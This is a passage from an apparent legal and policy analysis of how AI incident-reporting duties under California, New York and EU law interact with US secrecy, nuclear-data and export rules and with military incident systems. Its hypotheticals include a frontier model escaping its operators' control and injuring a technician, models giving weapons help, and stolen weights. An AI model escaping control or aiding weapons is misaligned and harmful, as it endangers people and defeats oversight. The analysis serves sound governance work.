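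New York's office can also accept a federal standard, but because the state's deadline is 72 hours, a seven-day federal rule could qualify in California and fail in New York. Illinois law imposes its duties on developers in addition to those under other laws, so a company there would have to file both reports unless an express provision let the federal report replace the state's.

Congress could replace the state reports without Cal OES's agreement by passing a law that pre-empts, or overrides, state law. It has not done so for AI incident reporting, and the task force can't override a state statute by issuing a statement. The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. It would create federal transparency rules similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act and, for three years, block state laws on the "development" of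 AI models but not on their "deployment". Transformer reported strong opposition from House Democrats, who will hold the majority from January, and scepticism among Republican leaders. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advised businesses in April to stay ready to comply with the existing mixture of laws, which still looks sound. Unless Congress or Cal OES acts, a developer that has reported a critical safety incident to the Pentagon must still report it to California.

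## When secrecy and export law limit what a report may say

A US developer can have a duty to report an incident to California or the European Union and still commit a federal crime by describing it in full. The restrictions come from classification rules, the Atomic Energy Act's rules on nuclear data, and export controls. They usually apply to particular facts, not the whole report, so the developer can often still file a report, though it may be very short.

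### Classified information

Executive Order 13526 governs most classified information in the United States. A person may receive such information only if a federal agency has given them a clearance, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know it for official work. Under the order, the executive branch determines who has a "need to know", so a state legislature can't create that need by passing a reporting law.

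Some state officials have access to classified federal information. Under a 2010 order, federal agencies can sponsor clearances for state staff, normally up to the Secret level, and can give a governor access without a background investigation. But a developer would still need federal authorization to file a classified report with the state, and it would have to use an approved system, which Cal OES's online portal presumably isn't.

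Suppose the Air Force runs a frontier model on a classified network, and the model escapes its operators' control and injures a technician. The developer has to report this to California as a loss of control. Because Cal OES's form requires so little detail, the developer might write only that a customer lost control of one of its models on 3 March 2027 and that one person was hurt. If those facts are unclassified, it can file them without naming the customer, the network or the mission.

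Even those facts might be secret, because the date could point to a particular operation. The order also lets officials classify a combination of facts that are harmless separately. The developer has to follow the agency's classification guidance and ask when it is unclear, and an answer could take longer than California's 15 days. SB 53 doesn't pause the deadline for a federal review, but it lets developers amend their reports. The safest course is therefore to file whatever is clearly unclassified and add to it later.

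If the agency answers that the incident's existence is classified, the developer can't file anything. A valid federal restriction overrides a conflicting state duty, so a court would very probably excuse the developer. The outcome is less clear when the facts are unclassified but the contract limits what the developer may disclose. The Pentagon's standard security form for classified contracts restricts the public release of even unclassified information about the work, but a confidential filing with a state agency isn't obviously a public release.

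Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. A developer with authorized access can challenge a classification it thinks is improper, but the information stays secret during the challenge. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If the developer's engineers later find the same fault on their own computers, without using anything they learned from the Air Force, they can normally report it.

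### Nuclear data that is secret from the start

The last point doesn't necessarily hold for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called *Restricted Data*, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. *Security Classification of Information* traces the category to 1946, when Congress kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls while transferring responsibility for atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission.

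Nuclear weapons data can be classified even if it does not come from the government, as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that such data is classified from the moment anyone creates it. They recount that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and that the government then classified his work.

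The Energy Department's regulations make the doctrine look less automatic. Under § 1045.90, only the secretary or deputy secretary may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer on a commercial server isn't Restricted Data until someone signs such a decision. The government could reply that the statute covers "all data" and contains no such condition.

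The department seems to have used this power very rarely. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, first reported that the only case was SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. It published a correction after the department's classification director remembered at least one more, also involving laser enrichment. Neither case helps much in predicting how officials would treat a chatbot's answer.

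#### Whether a model can produce Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson think that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb "may well" be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled them from public sources. They rely on a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had used interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and the judge temporarily blocked publication.

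The comparison is reasonable because language models are good at combining scattered facts, but the precedent is weak. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and binds no other court. The government then dropped the case as moot. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether "born secret" violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people generate with a language model. They also describe classifying AI research as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

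A developer writing an incident report has a further defence, because the Act's main offence applies to someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A company that sends a transcript to Cal OES as a warning doesn't fit that description well. But Zhang and Henderson observe that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less inferred the required state of mind from the danger of the information. Another offence, for contractors and others with authorized access, requires no expectation of injury and could cover a developer that takes part in federal nuclear testing.

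Under Energy Department rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), people with authorized access must also follow a "no comment" policy that bars them from confirming the accuracy of classified information that has already appeared in public. So if a user posts a chatbot's bomb design online, the developer's best-qualified expert might not be allowed to tell California whether the design would work.

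The same doctrine could affect the model itself. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people can extract nuclear secrets from openly published weights, the weights might be Restricted Data. With a closed model, whose developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. An authority could then find it harder to get a copy of the weights for its own tests than to get a description of the problem.

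#### Whether the Act displaces state reporting

Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Atomic Energy Act might override state laws on nuclear information risks, because it has no clause preserving them. They were discussing SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. The argument is weaker against SB 53's reporting duty, because that duty doesn't regulate who may possess or share nuclear data. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also allowed punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though federal law governs nuclear safety. California could probably still require a short report that contained no Restricted Data.

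The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of the question about AI models by confirming that they can produce restricted data. Its list of AI nuclear incidents includes "the generation of restricted data", according to Deseret News (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill would have national laboratories test the largest developers' models, with a first report to Congress within a year. That summary doesn't mention reports to the states. The House record for U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 27 July. Like the Moran bill, it will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

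### Export controls and the AI Office

Unclassified information can still need a licence before it leaves the country. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover weapons and the "technical data" needed to make or use them. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, including some equipment for growing pathogens. Under both, emailing controlled details to the AI Office in Brussels is an export, even though Article 78 requires the office to keep them confidential.

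Most of an incident report would not be controlled. A developer can normally tell the AI Office when an agent escaped, which company it attacked, how many people were hurt and what the developer has changed. The model's instructions for making a weapon, or an expert's notes on which steps were correct, might be controlled. Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. An answer that repeats a textbook should therefore be exempt, but one that supplies a step missing from the published literature might not be. No court appears to have ruled on how this exemption applies to text that an AI model wrote.

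The ITAR generally require a licence or an exemption for any foreign recipient. The EAR depend more on the item and the destination, and are often lenient towards Belgium for biological technology because Belgium belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. A developer might therefore need a licence to send the AI Office details about a pathogen modified as a weapon, but not details about ordinary laboratory methods. Licences can take weeks, whereas the Code of Practice gives signatories two to fifteen days to submit a first incident report.

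A filing with Cal OES isn't an export if only US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons can read it. Showing controlled data to other foreign nationals counts as an export even inside California, so Cal OES might have to check who has access to its portal.

The rules on publication are less clear. The Export Administration Regulations mostly do not apply to published information, but the State Department has treated posting technical data online as an export. In 2013 it told the company Defense Distributed to take down files for 3D-printed guns, and it settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018.

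### What the Code of Practice lets a company leave out

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with this conflict in one kind of document, the Model Report, but not in another. Signatories must give the AI Office this report on a model's risks without redactions, except those "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The wording isn't limited to European laws, so it covers American classification rules and the Atomic Energy Act.

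The exception is necessary because a Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an evaluation about nuclear weapons, those samples could contain information that US law forbids the company to send.

Export controls probably count as "national security laws", since protecting national security is one of their main purposes, but the Code doesn't define the phrase. The AI Office could argue that the law doesn't "require" a redaction if the company could have obtained a licence but never applied for one. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement isn't a law, so it shouldn't justify a redaction on its own.

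The wording for serious-incident reports is narrower. Signatories may redact them only as far as necessary "to comply with other Union law". Read literally, this doesn't allow redactions that only American law requires. Yet the full report must include a root-cause analysis describing the model's harmful outputs and the inputs that led to them.

A company in that position would almost certainly break the voluntary Code rather than a US criminal law. It would still have to satisfy Article 55, which requires it to report "relevant information". Neither the Act nor the Code settles whether that includes information it would be a crime to send. The company could argue that it doesn't, and the Commission could answer that companies that sell in the EU must obey EU law, whatever other countries require.

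The Code's timetable makes the conflict less urgent. The root-cause analysis isn't due until the final report, which must be filed within 60 days after the incident is resolved, so the company could file a general account on time and then apply for a licence. The Code also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its testing methods. These use unclassified problems that resemble the secret ones, so a company can often report the results more fully, although a good proxy score is only indirect evidence about the real task.

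### Article 346 and the member states

Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. The article also lets states take necessary measures to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms.

Article 346 gives this right to member states, not to companies. If the French defence ministry tested a French developer's model and found that it could help with a weapon, France could refuse to give the AI Office the results. The developer couldn't invoke the article, and neither could the United States, which isn't a member state. To redact an incident report under the Code's "other Union law" wording, the developer would need a French law or order forbidding disclosure as well as Article 346. Although the article is EU law, it permits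 France to withhold information and doesn't order the company to do so.

The words "it considers" give governments broad but limited discretion. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled against Finland and several other states that had relied on an earlier version of the article to avoid customs duties on military imports. The Court held that a state must show why it needs the exception. It also noted that officials who handle sensitive customs data can be bound to secrecy. The Commission could make the same point about Article 78 if a government refused to share anything about a dangerous model. Under Article 348, it could also take the government directly to the Court, which would hear the case in private.

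### A finding in classified testing

Suppose a US developer gives its newest model to a federal laboratory, which tests it on a classified network and finds that it gives meaningful help towards a nuclear or biological weapon. Similar testing has already taken place. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the Energy Department's nuclear specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that the company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

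The developer does not have to file an incident report because nobody has been hurt, but it may still have to address the finding in its risk summaries for Cal OES, its Model Report for the AI Office and any public transparency report. The table shows what it is allowed to tell each audience, assuming the laboratory has classified the transcripts.

| Information | Cal OES | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
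| Classified transcripts | No (settled) | No (settled) | No (settled) |
| Unclassified details under export control | Yes, if only US persons can read them (settled) | Only with a licence, if the item needs one (settled) | Arguable |
| The laboratory's general conclusion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The fact that the government tested the model | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| The developer's own independent biological test, in general terms | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled) |
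| The developer's own independent nuclear test, in general terms | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

The laboratory's general conclusion is "unknown" because no published rule establishes whether a failed AI weapons test is itself classified. The developer can share the conclusion with all three if the laboratory confirms that it is unclassified and the testing agreement allows it, but with none of them if the laboratory classifies it. The developer may not know the conclusion in any detail, since the laboratory can explain it only to employees with clearances.

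The existence of such testing isn't always secret, since Anthropic told a news outlet about its 2024 tests. But another agreement might forbid the developer from mentioning the testing, and a more sensitive programme might be classified altogether.

Secrecy law treats nuclear and biological weapons most differently when a developer reports on its own tests. Biological information has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a company that independently finds a biological danger can describe it in general terms. A general statement about a nuclear danger contains no design data either, so an uncleared team could probably make one. The statement is riskier if it relies on a cleared employee's judgement that the model's answers were correct, because it might confirm classified information.

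The developer also has to be careful about what it denies. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Secrecy law can require the developer to leave out the finding, but not to announce that its model showed no sign of helping with weapons. If the developer published that claim despite knowing the result, it would have trouble arguing that it had acted in good faith.

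### What an authority can do with a general statement

A report could avoid these difficulties by leaving out the secret details. The developer could write: "Government testing found that our model could meaningfully help a user develop a nuclear weapon. We have delayed its release. Federal law prevents us from saying more." If the laboratory has cleared that wording, it contains no weapons data and fits on California's form. If the same model later contributed to an attack, a similarly short statement would probably satisfy SB 53.

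The reply is convincing about California's legal duty. It is less convincing about the EU, where reports under the Code should describe the chain of events and eventually include a root-cause analysis. However, a general account should be enough for the first report.

An authority can do a fair amount with a three-sentence statement. Cal OES could ask the Energy Department whether the danger was continuing, or seek a briefing for a state official with a clearance. California's attorney general could compare the statement with the company's public claims. The AI Office could ask the company what safeguards it had added and test the model with European experts, who wouldn't need the American transcripts. If it found a serious risk, the Commission could require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

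But none of them could tell from the statement whether the model had supplied a missing step or only saved an expert some time. They couldn't check whether a new filter blocked the dangerous answers, or tell other developers which questions to test. If a second company filed the same three sentences a month later, Cal OES would know two models were dangerous but not whether they shared a fault.

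## What military incident systems record, and who outside them is told

Military investigators can examine wreckage, logs and witnesses that Cal OES or the AI Office might never have access to. But armed forces mostly classify an incident by the harm it caused, not by whether AI was involved. In the United States, a drone crash, an air strike that kills civilians and a false intelligence report go through different processes. None of these processes gives a civilian user of the same AI model a clear right to a warning.

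### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, along with some less independent ones. The armed forces must test these weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve certain types before development and again before use. Its broad definition of "failure" includes coding errors, human mistakes and enemy jamming. The directive mainly sets rules for preventing failures, not for reporting them.

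It also covers only weapons, so software that recommends targets to an officer may fall outside it, even if the officer nearly always follows the recommendation. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The new version does not appear to be public yet.

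The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees when it changes the directive, and the 2025 act requires annual reports to the committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires a report when a weapon malfunctions.

### Whether the October 2024 framework still applies

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework for AI in national security. The framework banned some uses and required safeguards for "high-impact" ones. Agencies had to monitor those uses and keep an annual inventory of them. The inventory could have helped an investigator find where else an agency was using a faulty model, though an inventory doesn't record incidents.

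The framework almost certainly no longer applies. It was guidance issued under NSM-25, and NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, are to write the replacement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Those rules will largely determine whether agencies have to record AI failures in a common form. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes a White House promise of "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". That describes accountability to commanders and the president, not to a civilian regulator.

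### Mishap investigations and the safety privilege

The Pentagon's accident rules are much older and apply whether the cause was an AI model or a mechanical fault. They define a *mishap* as an unplanned event that causes injury, death, work-related illness or property damage. The most serious category, Class A, includes mishaps that cause a death or millions of dollars in damage. If a frontier model controlling an Air Force vehicle ran over a technician, the Air Force would have to record and investigate the accident. Harm from direct enemy action is not a mishap, and friendly fire has its own investigation rules.

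A serious aircraft accident normally leads to two investigations. Safety investigators try to find the cause quickly so that other crews can avoid the same accident. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for courts, disciplinary proceedings, families and the public. The Air Force publishes many of the legal reports, which usually include an opinion on the cause.

The *safety privilege* protects the first investigation. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military can withhold those statements, along with the investigators' own analysis, conclusions and recommendations. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), a severely injured Air Force pilot had sued the makers of his ejection equipment. The companies used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements from the safety investigation, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold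 them.

The argument about candour is strong here, because an engineer is more likely to admit having skipped a software test if the admission won't end up in a lawsuit. But the most candid account of the cause then stays inside the military. Safety officials can still remove the confidential material and circulate the lesson, or bring in the manufacturer's engineers, but the officials decide whether an outsider needs to know.

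An AI failure that causes no injury or damage does not count as a mishap. The armed services also collect reports of hazards and near misses, but mainly for their own use.

### Civilian harm

A different process applies when a US operation may have killed or injured civilians. Under a December 2023 Pentagon instruction, military commands assess these cases, including allegations from outside groups. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices that ran much of this process, so it is uncertain how well it still works.

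Congress also requires an annual report on civilian casualties from US military operations. It must give the date, place and type of each operation and the estimated number of casualties. The statute doesn't require the report to identify the software the military used. The report could therefore state that a strike killed twelve civilians but omit that a targeting model had relied on an old map.

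### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and the analyst who wrote the report had used AI, according to the CNN exclusive *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026).

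Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. The formatting may have done as much damage as the original error, since commanders might have asked more questions if the result had still looked like a chatbot's answer.

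Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war."

#### What is confirmed

The US government has not publicly confirmed any of this. The story rests on four anonymous sources, and only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Other outlets, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeated CNN's account, so their reports add little support.

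The Pentagon did not reply to CNN. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

Some retellings are more definite than the original. TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster, attributes the false report to a US military AI system, although the chatbot may have been a commercial product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, as a possibility, but nobody has confirmed it. The military's internal tools may not differ much from commercial ones. A former senior official told CNN that they are mostly copies of commercial tools "wearing lipstick".

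#### Whether anyone outside the military knew

None of the published accounts mentions a report to a civilian regulator. No one was hurt, so neither the EU nor the state laws would have required one, even without their exclusions for military and federal activity. The White House's October demand for incident reports probably wouldn't have led to one either, because it was aimed at AI companies and this chatbot gave a wrong answer rather than escaping anyone's control.

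Congress is more likely to be told. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of any "significant intelligence failure". A false nuclear alarm that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship seems to fit that description well. The Pentagon also has rules for reporting highly sensitive intelligence matters to its oversight official, who can pass them to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small body that advises the president.

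Within days, senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons responded by asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also raised a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data, and asked whether the military had kept other significant failures from the public.

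Their letter cites only public reports, so senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees may have first heard about the ship from CNN. But senators who had received a classified briefing couldn't have mentioned it in an open letter.

| US process | Trigger | Would the ship case qualify? | Possible readers outside the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishap investigation | Injury or damage | No | Families and the public, for the legal report |
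| Civilian-harm assessment | Possible civilian casualties | No | Congress and the public, once a year |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in a weapon | Probably not, since a chatbot is not a weapon | Congress, for approvals and policy changes |
| Intelligence oversight | Significant failure or sensitive matter | Probably | Intelligence committees; Intelligence Oversight Board |

An inspector general would have an advantage over a civilian regulator because investigators with clearances could read the analyst's prompts, compare them with the underlying intelligence and identify the model. The senators also asked for more public disclosure of the findings, but an inspector general can't publish classified facts.

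### Britain and France

Britain publishes more about the causes of military accidents. The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety and investigates serious accidents. It is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the commands that run operations, and it publishes many of its inquiry reports with sensitive passages removed.

One of these inquiries covers a failure of military automation that is better documented than the Chinese ship case, although it involved conventional software. In June 2018 a Watchkeeper, an army surveillance drone, was landing in Wales when its system failed to register that it had touched the ground and automatically aborted the landing. The operator saw the drone leaving the runway and cut the engine, but the drone had already started to climb again and came down in a tree. Anyone designing an automatic landing system can learn from that sequence.

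Since November 2024 the ministry has also had an AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to manage its risks throughout a system's life. Someone inside the ministry is therefore responsible for AI failures, but a hospital that uses the same model has no right under the policy to be told about them.

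France, an EU member state, has a specialised body, BEA-É, that investigates accidents and serious incidents involving military and other state aircraft. It publishes reports on their causes and can send safety recommendations to manufacturers. If faulty vision software caused a French military drone to crash, the investigation could therefore lead to a public warning, even though the EU's AI Act would not require one. But BEA-É deals only with aircraft, so it would not investigate a chatbot that misled a French intelligence analyst. The American mishap rules would not cover that case either.

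### What the model's developer can see

If the analyst's chatbot ran on a commercial model, the model's developer would be best placed to fix the fault but might be the last to hear of it. On an isolated military network, the prompts, answers and logs stay with the government. During its legal dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026, Anthropic told a federal court that it could not see what military users typed into Claude on such networks, alter the model remotely or switch it off.

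OpenAI described a more open arrangement in February 2026. Its models for classified work would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that the company operates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. Those employees might well notice a failure, but if the details were classified, they couldn't share them with uncleared colleagues who maintain the version that hospitals use.

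An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 strengthened the Pentagon's own oversight of AI tools used to write military software. Approved services must guarantee that government data and prompts will not be shared or used to train outside models, and must let designated authorities audit and monitor how the services are used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. If a model were later found to have inserted a security flaw, the Pentagon could use those records to find the affected programs, but the model's developer might still have no access to the prompts that produced the flaw.

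#### What the contract allows

A developer that does learn of a failure may need permission to report it. A long-standing clause in Pentagon contracts forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their work to "anyone outside the Contractor's organization" without written approval. They must request that approval at least ten business days in advance. This is normally two weeks, which would use up almost all of California's 15-day deadline and far exceed New York's 72 hours.

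The clause isn't in every agreement. In 2025 the Pentagon engaged OpenAI through an "other transaction", a type of prototype agreement that doesn't automatically include the standard procurement clauses. The company's freedom to disclose then depends on negotiated terms that outsiders usually can't read. State officials may therefore be unable to tell whether a contract strictly conflicts with SB 53 and so removes the duty to report.

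NSPM-11 also restricts fixes to the model. Agencies must ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval, as quoted by Gokmen. The Pentagon has a legitimate reason for this, because a supplier could endanger troops by changing a model during an operation. But if the developer finds a dangerous fault through its civilian customers, it can correct the civilian version the same day, while the military continues to use the faulty one until someone approves the change.

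The memorandum may also make suppliers more cautious about what they disclose. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring. A single report to a regulator is unlikely to count as repeated action. However, the government has already briefly banned Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Another supplier might disclose less to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon.

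No general federal rule clearly requires the military to tell a developer that its model has failed. A contract can require it, and the military often has a reason to tell the developer anyway, because it wants the fault fixed. That reason no longer applies if the analysts stop using the chatbot or switch to another supplier.

### Warning civilian users of the same model

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US agencies, including the Pentagon, decide together whether to tell a manufacturer about an unknown flaw they have discovered in its commercial software or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. If military testers found a way to steal a model's weights through a bug in its software, this process could lead to a warning. It is poorly suited to a model that misreads cargo manifests, because there is no bug to patch in the usual sense.

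The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, a closer equivalent for hardware, lets agencies and contractors alert one another to defective parts, so that a bad valve found in one missile can be replaced in others. A similar service for AI models could notify every participating company that used a faulty model. But it would have to reach hospitals and software firms, most of which don't work for the Pentagon.

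The main objection, as with the state reports, is that an alert could help an attacker. For some weaknesses this is a good reason to delay the alert, for example if painting a particular phrase on a truck made a targeting system ignore the truck.

The argument for secrecy is less persuasive for the kind of mistake that CNN described. A customs service that used the same model to screen cargo would only need to know that the model had misidentified goods from a manifest, and that officers should check its answers against the original documents. That warning wouldn't reveal the ship, its location or the intercepted messages. The Pentagon might still refuse to issue it, because a warning so soon after CNN's story could confirm an incident that the department has declined to comment on.

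## Seven test cases: which weapons-relevant incidents reach which authority

Of the seven incidents below, the developer clearly has to tell a civilian authority about only one, a biological attack with more than 50 casualties. Another, harm from a police surveillance system, will probably become reportable in the EU from December 2027. For the other five, there is either no duty to report or the duty is open to dispute, and the national security exemptions are seldom the main reason.

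Each case raises four questions: whether the law covers the use, whether the event is reportable, who receives the report, and who else may read it. Except in the surveillance case, the developer is a large American company that also sells in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. The answers for New York apply from 1 January 2027, when its law takes effect.

### 1. A chatbot helps with a biological weapon and nobody is harmed

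A public chatbot gives a user expert-level help towards a biological weapon, but the developer notices and closes the account before any harm occurs. The developer doesn't have to report the incident to anyone. The use is civilian, so Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act doesn't exclude it and Article 55(1)(c) binds the developer, but a serious incident under Article 3(49) requires harm. California's section 22757.11(d)(2), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, likewise covers harm from a catastrophic risk only once the risk has materialized, and New York's section 1420 follows California's definition. The federal practices of October 2026 cover only "uninstructed" actions, and the user instructed this one.

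An authority could still hear about the case from someone else. New York's office must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California has a similar channel. A relative who found the conversations could use either one, even though the event wouldn't meet the legal definition.

In the EU, a panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, even if nobody has been hurt. The panel can't see private conversations, so it is more likely to discover the model's weakness than to learn about this user.

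### 2. The same help, followed by an attack with more than 50 casualties

In the EU, one death meets the threshold in Article 3(49)(a). If the chatbot's help led to the attack, Article 55(1)(c) requires the developer to report it to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice sets a ten-day deadline. California and New York require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an attack that killed 45 people and made 100 others mildly ill would not qualify. If the attack exceeded that threshold, subdivisions (c)(1)(A) and (d)(2) of the California section would make it reportable, unless the chatbot only repeated public information or did not contribute materially.

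Cal OES receives a report within 15 days, and New York's office receives one within 72 hours. Both may pass reports to the federal government, but the public can't obtain them under either state's records law. The EU's AI Office must follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act.

The AI Office's copy could also reveal earlier incidents that nobody had to report. According to act legal, the full report must include patterns from the developer's monitoring that seem connected to the attack, such as data on near misses. If the chatbot had helped three other users with the same pathogen, the AI Office might learn about those cases only after people had died.

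The October practices don't cover the attack, because the killer directed the chatbot. The FBI would certainly investigate and could obtain the conversations with a warrant, but only if investigators discovered that the killer had used a chatbot. They would learn this from an incident report.

### 3. The developer finds the capability before release

A developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can give expert-level help with a pathogen. A reporting duty in the EU faces two obstacles, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and Article 3(49) requires harm. The finding does not fit any of California's or New York's four kinds of critical safety incident. It is also not a control incident under the October practices, because the model did what its testers wanted.

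Under California's subdivision (e)(2), giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can have another laboratory confirm the danger without having to publish a transparency report. State officials might still read about the finding in a summary of internal-use risks, unless it came from classified tests that the developer can't describe.

A good argument for requiring a report here is that the government would have the most time to prepare. Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus more on unreleased models, but they warn that if the duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to test less. A law that required reports of dangerous findings would therefore also have to require the tests.

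MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether the AI Act should cover technology in the testing phase. CNA reports on a US federal bill that would require companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. That example wouldn't cover a model that answers its testers' questions about pathogens.

### 4. A foreign state steals a model's weights and no injury is known

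No scope exclusion applies, since the stolen weights belong to a commercial developer. California's subdivision (d)(1) covers the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The weights might be worth $1 billion, and subdivision (l) counts intangible property, but the theft still doesn't meet the alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. Subdivision (c)(1) requires the model itself to do something harmful, and here the thief caused the harm. The same is true in New York.

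In the EU, it is unclear whether Article 55 requires a report of the theft, because copying a model leaves the original intact and causes none of the harms in Article 3(49). A company that signed the Code of Practice would probably report it anyway, since the Code covers cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office would then know about the theft of an American company's model, while Cal OES might not.

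An injury could also occur without the developer knowing, because a state that uses stolen weights to plan attacks is unlikely to announce it. If someone were hurt a year later, the developer would have to report to California only once it discovered that the stolen copy had played a part. Arnold and Llerena argue that theft should be reportable without harm. That would avoid the problem, since a developer can detect a theft from its own servers much more easily than it can trace what the thief does afterwards.

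The October practices don't treat the theft as a control incident, because people, not an AI agent, carried it out. The developer can report it voluntarily to CISA as an ordinary cyberattack.

### 5. A commercial model contributes to a mistaken strike

A targeting system built on a commercial model recommends the wrong building, an officer approves the strike, and civilians die. If the armed forces are European, Article 2(3) excludes the targeting system from the EU AI Act. The model's developer still has its Article 55 duties, but it is unclear whether a failure inside an excluded system can count as a serious incident.

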